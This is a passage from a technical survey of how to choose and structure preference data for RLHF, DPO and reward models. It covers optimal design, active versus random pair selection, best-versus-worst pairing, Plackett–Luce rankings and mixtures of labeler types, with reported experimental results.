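Han, Goyal and Ma first simulated data that followed the theory. They compared four designs: one computed from the true parameters, one computed from the reference model's parameters, uniform sampling of pairs, and sampling in proportion to the reference model's probabilities. The first two performed almost identically, whether each response had its own score or scores were linear in features. Uniform sampling needed more labels, especially at small budgets in the linear case, and reference-weighted sampling did poorly in both cases. In the simulation where each response had its own score, they drew the true rewards independently of the reference model and kept them close together, which favours using the reference model's parameters in place of the true ones.

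They then trained GPT-2-large to continue IMDb film reviews with positive sentiment, as scored by a classifier. In the first task, they generated two responses to each of 1,000 prompts and chose 175 of the pairs to label. In the second, they generated eight responses to each of 175 prompts and chose one of the 28 possible pairs for each prompt. The baselines used the first 175 pairs in the first task and the first two responses to each prompt in the second. Both baselines amount to random selection because the prompts and responses were freshly sampled at random. Over 30 runs of the first task and 80 of the second, the designed datasets gave more reward than the baselines for the same KL distance from the reference model.

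The third experiment trained Pythia-2.8B, a small open model, on 80,400 or 96,480 pairs selected from a pool of 160,800 existing HH-RLHF pairs (50% or 60% of the pool). GPT-4.1 compared the trained model's answers to 500 test prompts with the dataset's preferred answers, at three sampling temperatures. Models trained on the designed selection won more often than those trained on the baseline selection at both budgets and all three temperatures. With 500 prompts, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about 2.2 percentage points, so the consistent direction across the six comparisons is stronger evidence than any single comparison.

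This result is weaker evidence for "generate many, label few" than the IMDb result. Each prompt came with one ready-made pair, so the method chose which prompts to keep, not which responses to compare. The baseline used the first pairs in the file, which would be a narrower mix of data than a random half if the file groups pairs by source. Before DPO began, the supervised stage had already trained on the winning response from every pair in the pool, so both arms used information from all the labels, not just half.

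The calculation behind these selections is also simpler than the theory. It takes each response's final hidden state in the reference model and, for HH-RLHF, compresses it to 128 numbers. A linear fit to the reference model's log-probabilities stands in for $\theta^*$, and Frank–Wolfe then finds each pair's share of the budget. An optimal design with 128 features needs at most 8,256 distinct pairs, so a selection of 80,400 pairs with no repeats must include far more than the design needs. The criterion probably hardly distinguished between many of them.

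### Adapting the choice to earlier verdicts

A developer who labels in rounds can use early labels to choose later pairs. Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2025), in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, combine this with randomised exploration. Their algorithm randomly samples a reward function that is plausible given the labels so far, trains a policy on it, and pairs a recording of that policy's behaviour with one of an earlier policy's. It stores these pairs unlabelled until labelling them would increase the determinant of the information matrix by a set factor. It then picks pairs to label greedily by the D-optimal criterion, and stops early if the chosen pairs provide as much information as labelling the whole batch once would.

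In ten simulated runs of balancing a pole on a cart, where a formula supplied the preferences, the version with D-optimal selection reached the highest performance with significantly fewer queries. In the theoretical worst case, the number of queries must still grow in proportion to the number of rounds, so the reduction depends on the problem.

Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, argue that both D- and G-optimal design aim at the wrong target. These criteria look at how wide the uncertainty about a score gap is, and ignore where it lies. If the plausible range for one gap runs from 1 to 5, the winner is already clear. If the range for another runs from −0.2 to 0.3, the winner is unknown, even though the range is much narrower. Their greedy rule picks the pair with the largest value of

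$$\text{uncertainty in the gap}-|\text{estimated gap}|,$$

where "uncertainty" is half the width of the range. The first pair scores −1 and the second 0.2, so the rule asks about the second.

The paper proves the greedy rule's advantage in a deliberately simple case with $d$ unrelated pairs, where one pair has a small true gap $\epsilon$ and the rest have a gap of 1. A G-optimal method keeps cycling through all $d$ pairs until it resolves the hard one, which takes about $d/\epsilon^2$ labels. The greedy rule drops the easy pairs early and needs about $d+1/\epsilon^2$. For 100 pairs and $\epsilon=0.1$, the G-optimal method needs 10,000 labels and the greedy rule needs 200, ignoring constants and logarithms.

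On HH-RLHF, the greedy rule led to more accurate predictions of held-out preferences than random selection and four other methods. The experiment used features from a frozen Gemma 2 model, batches of 50 labels and 50 random splits of the data. D-optimal design improved quickly at first and then stalled. Uncertainty sampling, which always picks the pairs whose estimated preference is closest to even, started slowly but nearly caught up. On synthetic data designed to have many hard pairs pointing in one direction, uncertainty sampling did much worse than every other method because it concentrated its labels on those pairs.

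Zhao and Jun also had the trained reward models choose the best of eight responses to each of 1,000 new prompts. Two larger reward models scored the responses chosen by models trained with the greedy rule higher on average than those from every rival method, though some of the intervals for the differences included zero. The greedy rule's lead over D-optimal design was among the smaller ones. That fits the difference in goals, since the greedy rule puts the most emphasis on finding the winner of near ties, and a policy loses little reward by choosing the wrong side of a near tie. Zhao and Jun leave open how better preference prediction would affect a trained language model.

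Adaptive selection also complicates the statistics, because the standard confidence interval that Zhao and Jun use requires that earlier labels didn't influence the choice of pairs. Their algorithm with a full guarantee therefore collects a second set of labels for all the pairs it chose in its main rounds, and fits the final model to the new labels.

### Whether selection beats a random draw

The most direct test on language models did not support active selection. Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, used online DPO, in which the current policy generates the responses for each new round of labels. Their active method first chose the prompts where the policy was least certain what to write, then the response pairs with the largest gap in DPO's implied score. The random method drew from the same kind of pool with the same label budget. They tested four models with 1.7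 to 7 billion parameters on harmlessness, helpfulness and general instructions, with several automated judges and three runs per setting.

Random selection had the higher average win rate over the starting model in 17 of the 27 settings. It won all six with judges from OpenAI's GPT-5 family, the strongest in the study:

| Task | Model | Judge | Random | Active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | Llama-3.2-3B | GPT-5-mini | 85.5% | 78.5% |
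| Harmlessness | Qwen3-1.7B | GPT-5-mini | 85.1% | 66.4% |
| Harmlessness | Gemma-2B | GPT-5-mini | 68.5% | 65.1% |
| General instructions | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-5-nano | 53.4% | 49.1% |
| General instructions | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-5-mini | 58.1% | 51.6% |
| General instructions | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-5 | 54.7% | 49.0% |

Active selection looked best where training was unstable. When Gemma-2B was trained for harmlessness with Beaver, a safety reward model, random selection cut accuracy on standard benchmarks by an average of 9.6 percentage points, while active selection left it unchanged. The standard deviation under random selection was 15.9, which suggests that at least one run collapsed. Oh and colleagues suggest that active selection may reduce variance in such cases, but their other results don't support this consistently. On general instructions, with a weak reward model as judge, Llama-3.2-3B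 lost 9.4 points under active selection and gained 1.1 under random selection.

Each cycle of selection and training took 181 seconds with the active method and 9 with the random one. The extra time is not worthwhile for automated labels, but it might be trivial when doctors or lawyers do the labeling, provided the active selection helped at all.

Oh and colleagues think random pairs do well because a capable model's own responses are already varied and relevant. However, they tested only one selection rule, and it keeps no information matrix. The rule therefore doesn't account for directions that earlier labels have already settled, and it may keep selecting pairs that provide the same information. Their result is stronger evidence against this popular shortcut than against optimal design.

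Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, found large gains in a different setting. Thirty open models from 12 families answered each prompt, and an ensemble of small networks estimated each answer's score and its uncertainty. The researchers compared nine ways of choosing a pair, with a large language model as the judge. Their two new rules, which favor pairs with large predicted differences in quality, did better than the simpler rules, including random choice. They also matched or beat datasets built with fixed rules while using as little as one-sixth of the annotated data. Part of this reduction comes from judging two answers per prompt instead of the four in the original UltraFeedback recipe.

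The candidate pool may explain much of the difference. Thirty models of very different sizes produce some pairs that are far more useful than others, whereas several samples from one policy may be so similar that the choice of pair hardly matters. Selecting by uncertainty alone wasn't enough even in the varied pool, where the new rules also outperformed InfoMax, which picks the pair with the most uncertain outcome and is the closest of the nine to classical design.

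### When the features belong to one model

All these methods represent responses using a model's features, which change during training. Liu and colleagues note that designs for deep networks rely on local approximations whose quality nobody has fully studied. Zhao and Jun avoid the problem by freezing the network and training only a final linear layer. Han, Goyal and Ma trained the whole network in their IMDb experiment, but 175 pairs in batches of 32 make only six updates per pass through the data, so the features had little time to change. The design still did better in their HH-RLHF runs, which took over 1,200 updates, although the weak baseline makes it hard to say how much of the gain came from the features. Recomputing the features between rounds of labelling would help, but the pairs could then no longer be chosen in a single batch, which is what makes offline design convenient.

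A selected dataset may also suit only the model used to select it. If that model's features barely capture tone, two responses that differ only in tone have almost the same features, and almost none of the labeling budget goes to such pairs. The dataset would then have few labels about tone for training a later model that does represent it. Han, Goyal and Ma chose pairs and trained policies with the same reference model, so their experiments don't measure this risk. Melikidze and colleagues provide some evidence against it, since their selected data worked for training reward models as well as for DPO and other preference-training algorithms. But a fixed rule that pairs a small Qwen model's answer with a large one's helped only with DPO. Mixing in some randomly chosen pairs is a simple precaution for a dataset that other developers will reuse, because a random draw doesn't depend on what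 any one model can represent.

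## Pairing similar or very different responses

Swiss chess tournaments pair players who have similar scores so far, because the organiser doesn't know which of the two is stronger and wants the game to help settle it. In many DPO pipelines, the developer instead samples several responses to a prompt, scores them all with a reward model, and pairs the best with the worst. This pairing has a different aim, since the developer already has scores for both responses and wants an example to train the policy on.

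Training a reward model on human verdicts falls somewhere in between. The developer still wants informative verdicts, but mainly to learn what judges like in general rather than how two particular responses rank.

### When every response has its own score

Suppose two responses have a true score gap $u$, so the better one wins with probability $p=\sigma(u)$. Let $y$ be 1 if the better one wins and 0 if it loses. The log-probability of the verdict is $y\log p+(1-y)\log(1-p)$, and its slope with respect to $u$ is $y-p$. Fisher information, the usual measure of how much an observation narrows down an unknown number, is the variance of that slope:

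$$\text{information about the gap}=p(1-p).$$

This is the same factor as in the information matrix. It equals 0.25 at a gap of 0, 0.105 at a gap of 2 and 0.018 at a gap of 4, so it takes about 14 verdicts at a gap of 4 to learn as much as one verdict on an even pair. If a champion beats a novice, the result fits a gap of 4 almost as well as a gap of 6. *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (2026) notes that the second derivative of the log-likelihood doesn't depend on who wins. An organiser with a rough guess at the scores can therefore calculate how much information a game will provide before anyone plays it.

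Glickman and Jensen turned this idea into a pairing method in *Adaptive Paired Comparison Design* (2005). The method starts with a probability distribution over each player's possible strengths. For every possible game, it calculates how far the result is expected to shift those distributions, measured by KL divergence. It then chooses the set of pairings with the largest total expected shift. According to *Swiss-system chess tournaments and unfairness* (2024), the method did better than a modified Swiss system for 50 players over 16 rounds, whether or not it started with useful prior information about the players.

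The method doesn't always pair evenly matched players, because it also accounts for how much is already known about them. Suppose two veterans are evenly matched and the variance of the gap between them is only 0.1, while two newcomers have an expected gap of 2 with a variance of 2. The newcomers' game is expected to provide about eight times as much information, even though its result is easier to predict.

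Examiners who rank schoolwork by comparing pairs of scripts also have to choose whether to pair similar or very different ones. *Parameter estimation methods in Comparative Judgement* (2024) describes adaptive schemes that match scripts of similar quality, and reports a claim by their leading advocate, Alastair Pollitt, that they reach the same reliability with fewer judgments than random pairing. Early estimates of quality are poor, so Crompvoets, Béguin and Sijtsma (2020), in *Adaptive Pairwise Comparison for Educational Measurement*, built uncertainty about each script into their selection rule. *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment* (2025) similarly changes Swiss pairing for human feedback, choosing pairs by expected information gain instead of by how close their running ratings are.

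### When responses share a feature

Now suppose that responses differ along one feature, such as how much detail they give, and that the developer wants to learn its weight $w$. If two responses differ by $d$ on this feature, their score gap is $u=wd$. The slope of the log-likelihood with respect to $w$ is $d(y-p)$, so

$$\text{information about the weight}=d^2p(1-p)=\frac{u^2p(1-p)}{w^2}.$$

The weight is the same for every pair, so the best pair has the largest $u^2p(1-p)$. Setting the derivative to zero gives $u\tanh(u/2)=2$, so $u\approx2.4$. At this value, the better response wins about 92% of the time.

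| Score gap $u$ | Better response wins | Separate scores: $p(1-p)$ | One shared feature: $u^2p(1-p)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.250 | 0 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.197 | 0.197 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.105 | 0.420 |
| 2.4 | 92% | 0.076 | 0.439 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.045 | 0.407 |
| 4 | 98% | 0.018 | 0.283 |
| 6 | 99.8% | 0.002 | 0.089 |

Comparing two equally detailed answers gives no information about how much judges value detail. A very large difference in detail gives little, because the verdict is almost certain whether judges give detail a large or a moderate weight. With 100 verdicts, the standard error of the estimated weight is about 15% of its value when the gap between the answers is 2.4 in log-odds, 41% when the gap is 0.5, and 34% when it is 6.

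This matches a standard result for logistic regression. In a dose–response study, the most efficient doses for estimating the slope of the curve lie 2.4 units on either side of its midpoint, on the log-odds scale. Choosing those doses, or pairs, requires a guess at the slope, but a bad guess loses only a moderate amount of information. The chosen pairs still provide 58% of the best possible information if the true weight is half what the developer assumed, and 42% if it is double.

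When scores depend on several features, two very different responses can have similar scores. If judges are split between a warm but vague answer and a curt but precise one, the developer can learn a lot from their verdicts about how they trade warmth against precision. To learn how much the two qualities matter in total, the developer also needs pairs in which one answer is better on both, and the 92% rule applies to those pairs too.

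Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, recommend pairs with varied features and moderate reward differences for this reason. They compared eight selection rules on two datasets and three language models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. One rule picked the pairs that the current model scored closest together, and another picked those it scored furthest apart. Two methods from classical experimental design, applied to the reward model's last layer, gave the strongest and most stable results. Labelling became even more efficient when judges could compare responses to different prompts, which greatly widens the choice of pairs.

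Random answers from judges make comparisons with large gaps much less informative. If a judge answers at random 10% of the time, as *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* assumed, the best gap for learning a shared weight falls from 2.4 to about 2.0. A verdict at a gap of 4 loses 77% of its information, because a win for the weaker response is then more likely to be a random answer than evidence about the weight. A verdict on an evenly matched pair loses only 19%.

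Inattention can also make a pair look close when it isn't. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) models a judge whose attention multiplies the score gap. At an attention level of 0.1, a response that is better by 2 points wins only 55% of the time. That verdict is almost as random as one on an evenly matched pair read with full attention, but it carries only about 1% as much information about the scores. A rule that selects pairs with split verdicts could therefore use its budget on pairs that judges didn't read properly.

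### What DPO learns from a pair

DPO uses each pair as a training example, so the quality of the winner matters as well as the information in the verdict. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, work out which policy minimises the DPO loss when the chosen responses come from one distribution, $\pi_w$, and the rejected ones from another, $\pi_l$:

$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_w(y\mid x)}{\pi_l(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

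A response gains probability if it is more common among the winners than among the losers. The formula assumes that the two responses in a pair are independent draws. Best-versus-worst pairing breaks this assumption, because the response with the higher score always wins. With unlimited training, DPO could then keep widening the gap between them. The formula is therefore a better guide to which responses gain probability than to how much they gain.

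To test the theory, Pan and colleagues took five responses to each prompt and ranked them with a strong reward model. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on different pairings of these responses and measured its win rate, corrected for length, on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which a language model compares answers. The prompts came from two public datasets, Open Assistant 2 (4,603 prompts) and UltraFeedback (41,633 prompts).

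| Chosen / rejected response | Open Assistant 2 | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|
| Best / worst | 20.9% | 36.5% |
| Best / low | 19.2% | 34.5% |
| Best / medium | 19.3% | 34.2% |
| Best / high | 19.6% | 33.6% |
| High / worst | 17.4% | 30.9% |
| Medium / worst | 17.0% | 26.7% |
| Low / worst | 15.2% | 25.8% |
| Best response only, ordinary supervised training | 18.7% | 35.8% |
| No further training | 12.7% | 12.7% |

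On UltraFeedback, changing the rejected response moved the win rate by at most 2.9 percentage points, while changing the chosen one moved it by 10.7. Supervised training on the best responses, without any comparisons, came within a point of DPO on best-versus-worst pairs. Much of the apparent benefit of extreme pairs therefore comes from imitating good answers. Pan and colleagues also cite earlier work by Khaki and colleagues, in which pairing the best response with a random one worked about as well as pairing it with the worst.

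Widening the reward gap between chosen and rejected responses helped a little. When the researchers changed only the rejected responses, increasing the average gap from 1.9 to 3.5 raised the win rate from 31.6% to 33.0%. In another dataset, increasing it from 1.3 to 4.5 raised the win rate from 28.4% to 29.2%. These gains equal 0.3 to 0.9 percentage points per point of reward gap. Raising the quality of both responses together, with the gap roughly fixed, raised the win rate by 2.3 to 4.0 percentage points per point of reward.

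This may explain why, in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, always pairing a small model's answer with a large model's helped DPO but not reward models. DPO can benefit from the large model's answers whatever they are paired with. A reward model has to learn from the difference between the two answers, and it learns little when that difference is nearly always obvious.

### Whether large margins speed up learning

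Su, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Reveal the Mystery of DPO*, offer a theoretical case for extreme pairs. They show that DPO converges faster if the dataset contains more pairs with a large reward gap on which the policy's own probabilities also show a large, matching gap. Their proof puts an upper limit on the size of the loss gradient during training. The limit includes the factor

$$1+\mu\gamma c_0,\qquad c_0=\sigma(m)\,\sigma(-m)-1,$$

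where $\gamma$ is the share of large-margin pairs, $m$ is the margin that counts as large, and $\mu$ is how often the developer samples those pairs compared with uniform sampling. Since $c_0$ is negative, a larger $\mu$ lowers the limit. The published theorem restricts $\mu$ to values below 1, which would mean sampling these pairs less often and getting a worse limit, so the argument only works if $\mu$ can exceed 1.

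Even with that correction, faster convergence doesn't mean the policy learns more, and the theorem doesn't address the quality of the final policy. The product $\sigma(m)\sigma(-m)$ is $p(1-p)$ again. The loss is nearly flat at large margins, so large-margin pairs lower the limit and verdicts on them carry little information. If the policy already ranks a pair correctly by a wide margin, the pair's gradient is small because there is little left to learn from it.

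Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, tested whether strong preferences should get more weight. Their method compares two preferences to see which is stronger, for example whether A beats B more clearly than C beats D, and requires DPO to give the stronger one a larger margin. They took these labels from UltraFeedback's numeric ratings and tried two ways of choosing which preferences to compare. One made every preference the stronger of the two equally often. The other paired preferences at random, so a preference stronger than 90% of the rest was the stronger one 90% of the time, and weak preferences rarely were.

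With a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, equal turns gave the best accuracy on held-out pairs, about 8 percentage points above the nearest baseline. But the gain came from weak preferences, and accuracy on strong ones fell. Training on random pairs gave lower accuracy but produced a model that wrote better answers. Accuracy counts near ties as much as clear preferences, though near ties matter little to a policy's reward. A developer who selects data by held-out accuracy alone could therefore favour close pairs that do little to improve the policy.

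### Side features in extreme pairs

DPO, like a reward model, can learn to favor a feature that only correlates with quality. If the preferred responses are usually longer, training makes long responses more likely.

Pairing the highest- and lowest-scoring responses strengthens such patterns. Suppose scores and lengths follow bell curves with a correlation of 0.3. In randomly drawn pairs, the higher-scoring response is longer 60% of the time. This rises to 73% if the developer pairs the best and worst of eight responses, and to 85% with a pool of 64. In pairs with nearly equal scores, the higher-scoring response is longer close to 50% of the time, so differences in length mostly cancel out.

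The quality of the rejected response matters relatively little, so the developer can select it for other traits, such as being about as long as the chosen response. The pair then still contains an excellent answer but doesn't teach the policy to write more.

Which features differ within pairs can greatly change the trained model. In *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits*, Cieślak and Łubiński (2026) had a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model propose engine designs that had to be feasible and meet a mass requirement. One fixed scoring model rated each design on both requirements. They combined the two ratings in different ways to rank the same pool of designs, built 4,000 pairs from each ranking, and ran DPO with the same settings and three random seeds. The contrast columns show how much better the chosen designs were than the rejected ones on each requirement.

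| How the ratings were combined | Feasibility contrast | Mass contrast | Single design succeeds | Success when selecting from 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.64 | 0.11 | 13.4% | 59.6% |
| Feasibility as a pass mark, then mass | 0.48 | 0.63 | 31.1% | 75.8% |
| Feasibility weight of 0.005 | 0.13 | 0.82 | 25.8% | 57.1% |
| Feasibility weight of 0.1 | 0.48 | 0.52 | 31.2% | 77.0% |

The two successful rules produced pairs that differed clearly on both requirements, although they shared only 15% of their pairs. Equal weights mostly paired feasible designs with infeasible ones, so the policy learned little about mass. The weight of 0.005 performed best in validation for picking a single design from a pool, but its pairs gave the lowest success rate when selecting from 16. A score that works well for finding the best response may therefore still be a poor way to choose training pairs.

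In a second experiment, three small models wrote signal-processing programs for detecting heartbeats. The researchers built 4,000 pairs per rule by matching the top four of 16 programs with the bottom four. For Microsoft's Phi-4-mini, the pass-mark rule led to 71.5% success, while a rule meant to balance the contrasts led to only 52.3%. Under the balancing rule, at least 97% of the model's readable outputs were the same program, which satisfies 51.2% of the test requests. If one response ranks near the top for many prompts, it can repeatedly be chosen as the preferred response, and DPO can raise its probability without teaching the policy to adapt to the prompt. Results for the Llama and Gemma models varied too much between seeds to say whether the balancing rule helped or hurt them. These experiments show that the definition of "best" matters, but they don't show whether close pairs would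 have done better, because all the rules paired high-ranked responses with low-ranked ones.

### Larger pools and scoring errors

Picking the highest-scoring response from a pool favors both good responses and responses that the reward model overrates. Suppose true quality has a standard deviation of 1 and the reward model's errors have a standard deviation of 0.5. In a pool of eight, the highest- and lowest-scoring responses differ on average by 3.2 in score but by only 2.5 in true quality. In a pool of 64, the differences are 5.2 and 4.2, so the scores overstate the gap by more in the larger pool.

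Occasional large errors are more dangerous. Suppose a reward model wrongly gives its top score to one response in 100, perhaps because the response confidently cites an invented expert. Such a response then ranks first in about 8% of pools of eight and 47% of pools of 64. With pools of 64, nearly half of the preferred responses DPO trains on have the flaw, although only 1% of the policy's own responses do. Checking the reward model on randomly drawn responses would hardly reveal the problem, since it would score 99% of them properly.

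A larger pool also makes the result depend more on how the scorer weighs different qualities. Cieślak and Łubiński count the responses that no other response beats on both of two scores. Rescaling one score can put any of these responses first, even though it doesn't change how accurately that score ranks responses. If the scores are unrelated, the expected number of such responses in a pool of $K$ is $1+\tfrac12+\dots+\tfrac1K$, which is 1.5 for two responses, 2.7 for eight, 3.4 for 16 and 4.7 for 64. In the untrained Llama and Phi models' pools of 16 heartbeat programs, the average was lower, at 2.2 to 2.3, because the two scores tended to rise together.

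The chosen response improves more and more slowly as the pool grows. *BEACON* (Wan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested a method that stops sampling once another response is unlikely to help enough to justify generating it. With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on AlpacaEval 2, the method used an average of 7.8 samples per prompt and reached a win rate of 33.5%, compared with 22.5% for a single sample and 36.0% for always taking the best of 32. For a developer building DPO pairs, a pool of about eight would probably provide most of the improvement in the chosen response, with much less exposure to the reward model's rare mistakes than a pool of 64.

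## Ranking three or more responses at once

A labeler who has read two answers about the wine stain can read a third and place it above, between or below them. Ranking all eight answers takes eight readings, whereas judging the 28 pairs separately takes 56. But a ranking holds less information than 28 separate judgments, and a labeler may compare two responses differently when others are shown with them.

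### A ranking as a series of choices

The Plackett–Luce model extends Bradley–Terry to rankings. The judge picks the best response from the whole set, sets it aside, picks the best of the rest, and continues until one is left. At each step, a response's chance of being the pick is its $e^r$ divided by the total for the responses still in the set:

$$P(1\succ 2\succ\dots\succ K)=\prod_{j=1}^{K-1}\frac{e^{r_j}}{e^{r_j}+e^{r_{j+1}}+\dots+e^{r_K}} .$$

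Suppose $e^r$ is 3 for A, 2 for B and 1 for C.

| Order | First choice × second choice | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 3/6 × 2/3 | 33.3% |
| A, C, B | 3/6 × 1/3 | 16.7% |
| B, A, C | 2/6 × 3/4 | 25.0% |
| B, C, A | 2/6 × 1/4 | 8.3% |
| C, A, B | 1/6 × 3/5 | 10.0% |
| C, B, A | 1/6 × 2/5 | 6.7% |

The three orders that put A above B add up to 60%, the same probability Bradley–Terry gives for 3 against 2, so including C doesn't change how A compares with B. This follows from an assumption that R. Duncan Luce published in 1959, now called Luce's choice axiom, that the odds between two options don't depend on which other options are available. Han and Xu (2023), in *A unified analysis of likelihood-based estimators in the Plackett–Luce model*, derive the Plackett–Luce model from this axiom and the assumption that successive choices are independent.

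DPO extends in the same way, with the policy's log-probability ratios in place of the scores. *Beyond Pairs* (2026) proposes a looser version that trains on several overlapping choices at once and becomes ordinary DPO when $K=2$.

### How much a ranking is worth

A ranking of eight responses gives 28 pairwise comparisons, but they aren't independent. Once a labeler has ranked A above B and B above C, the A–C comparison adds no information. Eight responses can be ranked in only 8! = 40,320 ways, so a ranking holds at most log₂(40,320), or about 15.3 bits, and less if some orders are more likely than others. Twenty-eight independent yes-or-no comparisons would have 2²⁸ possible outcomes, about 268 million, and could hold up to 28 bits.

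Bits measure how unpredictable the ranking is, which isn't quite the same as how well it pins down the scores. For that we can add up the Fisher information. If all the responses are equally good, a choice among $m$ of them contributes $1-1/m$ (the sum of the diagonal entries of its information matrix), and a single pairwise verdict contributes 1/2. A ranking of $K$ responses is therefore worth

$$2\left(K-1-\tfrac12-\tfrac13-\dots-\tfrac1K\right)$$

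independent verdicts spread evenly over the pairs. For eight responses that is 10.6, not 28. Ranking is still a bargain in reading time, since 10.6 separate verdicts would mean reading about 21 responses.

### Splitting a ranking into pairs

The InstructGPT researchers used rankings in 2022 to collect comparisons faster. Their reward-model data covered 33,000 training prompts. With four to nine responses per prompt, that makes roughly 200,000 to 1.2 million pairs. They split each ranking into all its pairs and used the Bradley–Terry loss instead of fitting Plackett–Luce.

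*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* explains that shuffling the pairs made the reward model overfit, because each response in a ranking of $K$ was used in up to $K-1$ separate updates in one pass through the data, or eight for a ranking of nine. Keeping all of a prompt's pairs in one batch element avoided this and saved computation, because the network could score each of the nine responses once and reuse the scores for all 36 pairs.

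Averaging the loss over each prompt's pairs also changes how much each prompt counts. Lambert notes that without averaging, prompts with more responses would dominate the loss. A ranking of nine responses would have six times the weight of a ranking of four, whereas averaging gives them equal weight. For equally good responses, the ratio that best reflects the information in the two rankings is about three to one, so neither method weights them correctly.

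Splitting can give the right scores even though it ignores the dependence between pairs. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, proved this for the case where rankings follow Plackett–Luce, the score is a weighted sum of known features, and the data covers those features. Each pair taken alone obeys Bradley–Terry, as A and B did above, so the dependence adds variance but no bias. With $d$ features and $n$ rankings (not pairs), the error shrinks roughly as $\sqrt{d/n}$.

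Fitting the full ranking is more efficient in large samples. (Their finite-sample bound is actually worse for the full ranking, by a factor that grows with $K$, but they put this down to a loose proof.) In their simulations with three random features and 10 to 500 rankings, the full-ranking fit had the smaller error, and its lead was wider at $K=9$ than at $K=4$. For equally good responses, each with its own score, the loss from splitting works out as follows:

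| Responses ranked | Pairs | Worth in independent verdicts, full ranking | Worth when split | Extra rankings needed if split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 2.33 | 2.25 | 4% |
| 4 | 6 | 3.83 | 3.60 | 6% |
| 8 | 28 | 10.56 | 9.33 | 13% |
| 9 | 36 | 12.34 | 10.80 | 14% |

That loss is small. The error bars are a bigger concern, because software that treats the 28 pairs as independent underestimates the variance by a factor of three.

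Splitting a ranking into pairs can also give the wrong scores if the developer keeps only some of the pairs. Building on work by Azari Soufiani and colleagues, Khetan and Oh (2016) set out the rule in *Data-driven Rank Breaking for Efficient Rank Aggregation*. If the developer pairs a response with any response ranked below it, they must pair it with every response ranked below it and give those pairs equal weight. If a labeler marks only the best and worst of eight responses, this settles the order of 13 pairs, but only the seven that include the best response are safe to use.

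Keeping only the first-versus-last pair also breaks the rule, and *Composite Marginal Likelihood Methods for Random Utility Models* (2018) proves that the resulting scores stay wrong however much data is used. In the three-response example, A comes first and C last 33.3% of the time, and the reverse happens 6.7% of the time, so the odds of A beating C appear to be 5 to 1 when they are actually 3 to 1. At $\beta=0.5$, with a reference model that produces A and C equally often, the trained policy would favour A by 25 to 1 instead of 9 to 1. Building best-versus-worst DPO pairs from human rankings introduces this exaggeration as well as the side features that extreme pairs bring.

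### Finding different types of labeler

Suppose three correct answers differ only in length. Half the labelers add two points to an answer's score for each step up in length, and the other half subtract two. When they compare the short answer with the medium one, the first half choose the medium one 88% of the time and the second half 12%, so the overall split is 50–50. The other two pairs also split evenly, so the pairwise totals are the same as if every labeler had tossed a coin.

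When each labeler picks the best of the three answers, the medium one wins only 12% of the time, because hardly anyone likes it most. Labelers choosing at random would pick it 33% of the time.

*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) gives the general result that pairs alone can't identify a mixture of annotator types, and that rankings of three or more responses are necessary. The survey credits "Qin et al.", but the result comes from *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2025). Pairs are not enough because opposite preferences can cancel, as in the length example. If half the population has feature weights $w$ and the other half has $-w$, every pair splits 50–50 whatever $w$ is.

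The positive half restates a 2012 theorem from econometrics by Fox and colleagues. It assumes that each person's score for a response is a weighted sum of known features, and that their choices follow the Plackett–Luce formula. It then needs four conditions:

- The distribution of weights across people has finite moments that don't grow too fast (the Carleman condition, which normal, uniform and exponential distributions all meet).
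- The features of every option can take any value in some open region around zero.
- People's weights are independent of the responses they see.
- Each set contains at least three options.

With infinitely many people, one choice per person from three responses is then enough to recover the whole distribution of weights, and nobody has to rank the other two.

The second condition is the hardest to meet with text, because a developer can't vary the warmth or accuracy of an answer continuously and independently of everything else. The features also matter because, without them, there can be too many unknowns. If two types of labeler each have their own free scores for the same three responses, there are five unknowns (two score gaps per type, plus the share of labelers who belong to the first type), but the first choices supply only two independent proportions. *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce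 Models from Structured Partial Orders* (2019) handles free scores for two types, but its consistency theorem assumes at least four alternatives and richer data than a single favourite from three.

Chidambaram and colleagues tested the idea on simulated people with three personality types, two of them exact opposites. Each person made one choice, from either two or three phrases. An algorithm alternated between estimating each person's type and training a model for each type. With three options instead of two, accuracy rose from 51.5% to 58.4% for one of the opposed types and from 55.0% to 58.4% for the other, but fell from 65.1% to 63.4% for the third. Models trained with the true types known reached 71% to 77%. Some of the gain may come from the extra information in a choice among three options rather than two.

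"Necessary" is too strong, because the negative result covers only people who each give a single anonymous verdict. Chidambaram and colleagues point out that many varied pairs from one person can identify that person's weights, though the number of pairs must grow with the number of features. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) shows that two verdicts from each person are enough for the less ambitious goal of estimating how much score gaps vary across people. Standard methods can't learn this from anonymous data.

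Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, suggest asking some labelers the same question twice. In the length example, two different labelers disagree about the short and medium answers 50% of the time, but a labeler asked twice disagrees with their own earlier answer only 21% of the time. If labelers answered at random, both figures would be 50%. The method assumes that labelers don't rely on their memory of the first answer, which seems doubtful if the repeat comes soon after. It also can't distinguish a labeler who answers at random from one who has no preference but must pick anyway. To separate the two, the developer needs to offer a "no preference" button.

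### When a third response changes the choice

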